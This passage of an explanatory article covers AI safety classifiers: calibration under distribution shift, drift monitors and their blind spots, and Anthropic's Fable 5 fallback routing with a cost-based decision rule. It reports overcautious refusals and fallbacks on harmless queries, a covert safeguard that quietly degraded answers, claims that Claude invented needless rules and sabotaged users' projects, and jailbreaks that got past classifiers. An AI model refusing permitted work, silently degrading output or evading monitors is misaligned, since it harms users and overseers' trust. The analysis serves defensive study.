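To estimate it, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell new embeddings from old ones and used the predicted odds. If the regression gives a calibration example a 75% probability of being new, the odds are 3 to 1 and the example gets a weight of 3. Limiting the weights to between 0.1 and 10 keeps any single example from dominating.

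For three of the four classifiers, all the weights were equal. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, but there were only a few hundred old and new examples, so a logistic regression can separate the two groups perfectly, even using chance differences. The regression then gives every calibration example almost no chance of being new, and every weight falls to the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights leave q almost unchanged, so the adaptation has hardly any effect.

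The software gives no warning when this happens. A common check, the effective sample size, even looks reassuring:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size measures how many examples the weighted data are worth, and a low value normally signals a problem. But in the collapsed cases it was 300 out of 300, because all the weights were at the limit and therefore equal. An operator should also check how many weights are at the limit.

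To fix this, Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. The regression could then no longer separate the groups perfectly. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both classifiers at 128. Leong did not measure whether the fix restores coverage on the other kinds of change.

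Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so a system that abstains on every query has 100% coverage. Leong did not measure how often this system abstained. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how the classifier scores harmful ones, so the improvement may come largely from a higher q that puts both labels in more sets. The weighting also has no guarantee here, because the weights are estimates.

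### Confidence after the embeddings change

The queries can also stay the same while their embeddings change, for example if a provider updates the embedding model but keeps the old classifier. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR workshop paper. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to the test comments' embeddings.

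AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. But the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It was more than 80% confident on 72% of the comments it misclassified.

Confidence stays high because noise changes the sign of a logit more reliably than it reduces its size. Suppose a toxic comment has a logit of 2, so the classifier labels it correctly with 88% confidence. If noise adds 3, the logit is 5, and confidence in the correct label rises to 99%. If noise subtracts 3, the logit is −1, and the classifier labels the comment harmless with 73% confidence. If the two changes are equally likely, accuracy is 50% but average confidence is 86%, close to the original 88%.

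An operator who tracks average confidence would probably notice a fall of 12 points within a hundred or so queries. They would still underestimate the damage, because average confidence was 73% but the classifier was right only about half the time. Measuring how accurate the classifier still is requires labelled examples. Sahoo and colleagues recommend testing and retraining the classifier after every update of the underlying model.

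The paper's claim that a tiny change causes this collapse is doubtful. It describes the noise as a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, or a total length of about 0.6. Adding that to an embedding of length 1 rotates it by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports a similar collapse from adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This should hardly affect AUROC, because it changes every comment's logit by nearly the same amount. Sahoo and colleagues used simulated changes and a single random seed, and they list the size of real changes between model versions as unknown. Their experiment is better evidence about how confidence behaves after a collapse than about how often updates cause one.

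### One strange query or a changed stream

A KS monitor can't flag a single strange query, though a distance measure of the kind used in T3 can. With a window of 100 scores, one query changes D by at most 0.01, while the alarm threshold in one of Leong's tests was 0.29. In a simulation, about 20% of the queries had to be of the new kind for the monitor to detect the change in at least 80% of runs.

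A stream can also change without containing any strange queries. If the share of medical questions rises from 5% to 40%, each question may still be close to a stored example, so a distance measure would flag none of them. A KS monitor could still raise an alarm if medical questions tend to have higher scores. A strange query needs special handling only for itself, but when the stream changes, the threshold that the operator uses for every query may no longer be valid.

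Some changes are too small for the KS monitor to detect but large enough to break a strict guarantee. Suppose an operator has chosen a threshold at which 1% of passed queries are harmful, and a new jailbreak then makes up 5% of the queries that pass. The failure rate rises to about 6%, but 5% is far below the 20% that the monitor needed to detect a change. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of only 4% in Leong's simulation, after about 930 queries. But its false alarm rate is uncertain. On mixed harmless traffic, it raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run of the experiment and on only 6.6% of streams in another.

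A small labelled sample could detect this change more reliably. Suppose the operator labels 100 random passed queries each week and investigates if at least four are harmful. At the original failure rate of 1%, the sample would trigger an investigation by chance in about 2% of weeks. At 6%, it would trigger one in about 86% of weeks, even if the attacks had the same scores as harmless queries.

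## What happens to a flagged query: the fallback in Claude Fable 5

A threshold determines which queries get flagged, but the operator still has to decide what happens to them. Many filters block them. Anthropic chose a milder approach for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When a classifier flags a query in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

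### Four subjects

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, is available only to vetted organizations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic lists three subjects that trigger the fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, adds a fourth, the development of frontier language models.

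For cybersecurity, the system card describes a probe and a language model arranged in two stages, as in Anthropic's earlier jailbreak filter. All of these classifiers look for subjects and tasks that Anthropic has specified, and Anthropic has not described any of them as OOD detectors. In Anthropic's posts, "out of scope" means outside the restricted subjects, not unfamiliar.

What happens to a flagged query depends on the product. In the apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and the app notifies the user. The API, which developers' own programs use to send queries, blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can opt in to the fallback.

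The switch can come late in a conversation. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Those turns may have been harmless preparation, but a weaker model that takes over can use whatever the stronger one has already worked out.

### "What is protein?"

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard oncology terms. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that could not fully evaluate the model because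 it refused or rerouted some of their prompts. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

The protein question was a false alarm about harm, but the classifier correctly identified its subject, and Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. A biology score can be close to 1 when the probability of harm is close to 0, so even a perfectly calibrated subject score can't be used as a probability of harm.

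Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than queries, and it includes correct triggers as well as false positives. If every session had 20 queries and each query independently had the same chance of triggering a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. As with the refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier filter, the rate among biologists could be much higher than the average.

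The company said it restricted so much biology because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It also wanted to release the model quickly, and a broad classifier takes less time to build than a precise one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the resulting false alarms a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately flag some requests that are probably harmless, and the margin for Fable 5 was larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that only just gets past the classifier may unlock only these probably harmless requests.

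### A safeguard that users could not see

The safeguard for frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips, originally worked differently. Fable 5 would give worse answers to these requests without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, and calls the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

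Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests of this kind now fall back to Opus visibly, like the others.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Anthropic's explanation on his blog. A visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because attackers can probe it by rewording a request until the notice no longer appears. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and ready sooner.

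That argument leaves out how secrecy hurts users with harmless queries. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or report the error, but someone who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may rely on it. The operator also loses the complaints that would reveal false alarms. Secrecy can also create lasting suspicion. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic was still denying that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' machine-learning projects. The company attributed some of the problems to Claude's tendency to invent unnecessary rules for itself during long tasks.

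### Fewer fallbacks since June

Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 30 | A new cybersecurity classifier blocks a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but flags more routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | A retrained biology classifier causes about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, which now go to Opus 5 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 brings some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
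| November 9 | Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The June change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic, weaker models could produce the same results.

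For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. If the new classifier still catches every request it should, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks means that at least 85% of the earlier ones were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop comes from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient boundary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports an 85% drop for Fable 5.1, which is probably the same August improvement.

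In Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. An operator can therefore choose a different fallback model for each subject, based on which model is weak enough at the dangerous task.

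### Choosing among three actions

The decision rule from the first section chooses between two actions. In papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters, C. K. Chow added a third, which is to reject a character and pass it on instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and d for a rejection, the average penalty for guessing is 1 minus the machine's confidence. The machine should therefore reject whenever its confidence is below 1 − d. With d = 0.1, it passes on every character for which its confidence is below 90%.

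The same reasoning works for a chatbot. Suppose p is the probability that a query is harmful, and the average costs are as follows:

- Answering with the strong model costs 100p, because a harmful answer costs 100 and a harmless one nothing.
- Using the weaker model costs 1 + 10p. Everyone gets a slightly worse answer, and an attacker gets much less help.
- Refusing costs 5(1 − p), because a harmless user gets nothing.

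| p | Answer | Weaker model | Refuse | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.98 | Answer |
| 0.03 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.85 | Weaker model |
| 0.15 | 15 | 2.5 | 4.25 | Weaker model |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 | 2.5 | Refuse |

Answering and falling back have the same expected loss when 100p = 1 + 10p, which gives p = 1/90, or about 0.011. Falling back and refusing have the same expected loss when 1 + 10p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 4/15, or about 0.27. The service should answer when p is below 0.011, fall back between 0.011 and 0.27, and refuse above that.

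Without the weaker model, the service would answer queries up to p = 0.048 and refuse the rest. Adding the fallback makes it more cautious with queries between 0.011 and 0.048, and more helpful with those between 0.048 and 0.27. This supports Anthropic's decision to combine a wide safety margin with a fallback. It also suggests that the API, which blocks flagged queries by default, should have a higher threshold than the apps.

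The middle band exists only if the fallback is pleasant enough to use. If the penalty for sending a harmless user to the fallback were 4.3 instead of 1, no query would be worth sending there.

The middle band also depends on how much harm the weaker model can do. On ExploitBench, without safeguards, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. If the weaker model did half as much harm as the strong one, the expected loss from using it would be 1 + 50p, and the band would shrink to between 0.02 and 0.073.

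But Opus 4.8 was already available to the public. An attacker whom Fable refused could have asked Opus directly, so letting Opus answer adds almost no harm. If we count only added harm, the weaker model's loss is 1 for every p, and the middle band runs from 0.01 to 0.8. This may be why Anthropic saw little need to refuse these queries outright in its apps. Anthropic still uses older classifiers to block a narrow set of queries about chemical and biological weapons.

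### When the probability is wrong

With three actions, a miscalibrated probability can put a query on the wrong side of either boundary. If the true probability is 3% and the classifier outputs 0.8%, the strong model answers the query, for an average loss of 3 instead of the fallback's 1.3. If the true probability is 15% and the classifier outputs 40%, the service refuses, for an average loss of 4.25 instead of the fallback's 2.5.

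Using probabilities from a balanced benchmark without the correction described earlier causes larger errors. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, a reported 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1%. The service then refuses a query it should answer, and the expected loss is nearly five times that of answering. Every query in the reported middle band has a true probability below 0.4%, so the service should answer all of them. On the uncorrected scale, the right boundaries would be 0.53 and 0.97.

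The system should not route an unfamiliar query by p alone, even if the classifier is well calibrated on familiar traffic. The request in an invented cipher from the first section had a p of 0.005, so the strong model would answer it. But the true probability might be 20%, in which case the expected loss would be 20 for answering and 3 for the fallback.

The fallback is a good choice when p is uncertain. In this example, if the true probability is below one third, the weaker model's expected loss is at most 1 higher than that of the best action. Answering could lead to a far higher loss, and refusing a harmless query gives a loss 4 higher than the fallback does. One reasonable rule is therefore to let a high distance score move a query from "answer" to "weaker model", but never undo a refusal. If labelled samples later show that most such queries are attacks, the operator can refuse them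 instead.

Anthropic doesn't describe such a distance check for Fable 5. If the classifiers give an unfamiliar attack a low score, the strong model answers unless its training leads it to decline.

### ComplianceGate and the 80% rule

*ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) proposes a query router for banks and other regulated companies. A small classifier gives each query one of six labels, based on three levels of difficulty and whether the query contains personal information. Queries with personal information stay on local servers, while others may go to another region. If the probability of the most likely label is below 80%, the router uses the most restricted label and sends the query to the largest model on local servers.

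This fallback raises the operator's costs without reducing the quality of the answer. A simple query costs six to eight times as much on the large model as on a small one.

Dey doesn't report calibrating the 80% threshold, and gives no reliability diagram or ECE for the classifier. The threshold is a configurable default, and Dey leaves adapting it to observed error rates for future work. The classifier's reported accuracy is 99.2%, but the paper doesn't show how many of its errors had a confidence above 80%, so the error rate above the threshold is unknown.

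Even with calibrated probabilities, the right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an unnecessary fallback. By Chow's rule, 80% is right if an unnecessary fallback is a fifth as bad as an error. If sending personal data abroad is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, the router should keep a query local whenever the probability that it contains personal information exceeds about 1%.

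Confidence in a single label is also the wrong quantity to compare with a threshold. Take two invented queries:

| Query | Simple, no personal data | Medium, no personal data | Simple, personal data | Router's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | Most restricted label |
| B | 85% | 0% | 15% | May leave the region |

The router restricts query A, where the classifier's uncertainty is only about difficulty, but not query B, which is 30 times as likely to contain personal data. Adding up the probabilities of the three personal-data labels would fix this.

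Dey didn't test unfamiliar queries either. The 80% rule would miss any that the classifier labels with high confidence, and ModernBERT was often highly confident. Dey lists detecting personal information in languages other than English as future work, so a Hindi message with an account number is an obvious risk. The classifier also reads only the first 128 tokens, so an account number that comes later affects neither the label nor the confidence.

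### What each fallback costs

| Fallback | Cost to a harmless user | Load on the operator | On unfamiliar queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | A somewhat worse answer | Low | May misunderstand them, but gives attackers less help |
| Stronger checker | A short delay | A second model for each flagged query | Helps only if its errors differ from the first classifier's |
| Human review | A long delay and less privacy | Very high | Often best, if the reviewer knows the language and subject |
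| Clarifying question | One more message | Low | Can make the query familiar, but users can lie |
| Refusal | No answer | Almost none | Needs no understanding of the query |

A stronger checker is often the natural first choice because most flagged queries are harmless, and the checker can release them without the user noticing. But it may fail on the same new inputs as the classifier it checks, and Young's test showed that good results on public prompts don't rule this out. An operator should test the checker separately on unfamiliar queries before relying on it for them.

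Having people review flagged queries before the model answers rarely works at scale. If a service with a million queries a day sends 1% of them to people who spend three minutes on each, it needs more than 60 full-time reviewers.

Reviewing conversations afterwards avoids the delay but can't prevent the first harmful answer. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying and flags some for later review. On Fable 5, this catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures don't cover attacks that both miss. Later review also requires storing data. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5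 traffic for 30 days, which led some of the independent evaluators to withhold their private test prompts.

A clarifying question is useful when a harmless user can easily supply what is missing. For a message in an invented cipher, the service can ask for plain text, which the classifier can then score normally. Asking works less well for the question about finding an address from a photo of a front door, because a stalker can claim to be a delivery driver. A service can check some claims in advance. Anthropic's verification programs give approved biology and security organizations access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Verification lowers the base rate of harm. If verified users are 100 times less likely to be attackers, a query's p of 10% drops to about 0.1%, and the strong model can answer it.

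Refusal is the only fallback that works equally well whether or not any model understands the query, but it turns away harmless queries when an unfamiliarity detector flags them by mistake. The MOOD monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. With the invented costs above, refusing those flagged among 1,000 such conversations would cost 4,920, while sending them to a weaker model would cost 984. The second figure assumes that the weaker model loses no more quality in Swahili than in English, which the operator would have to test.
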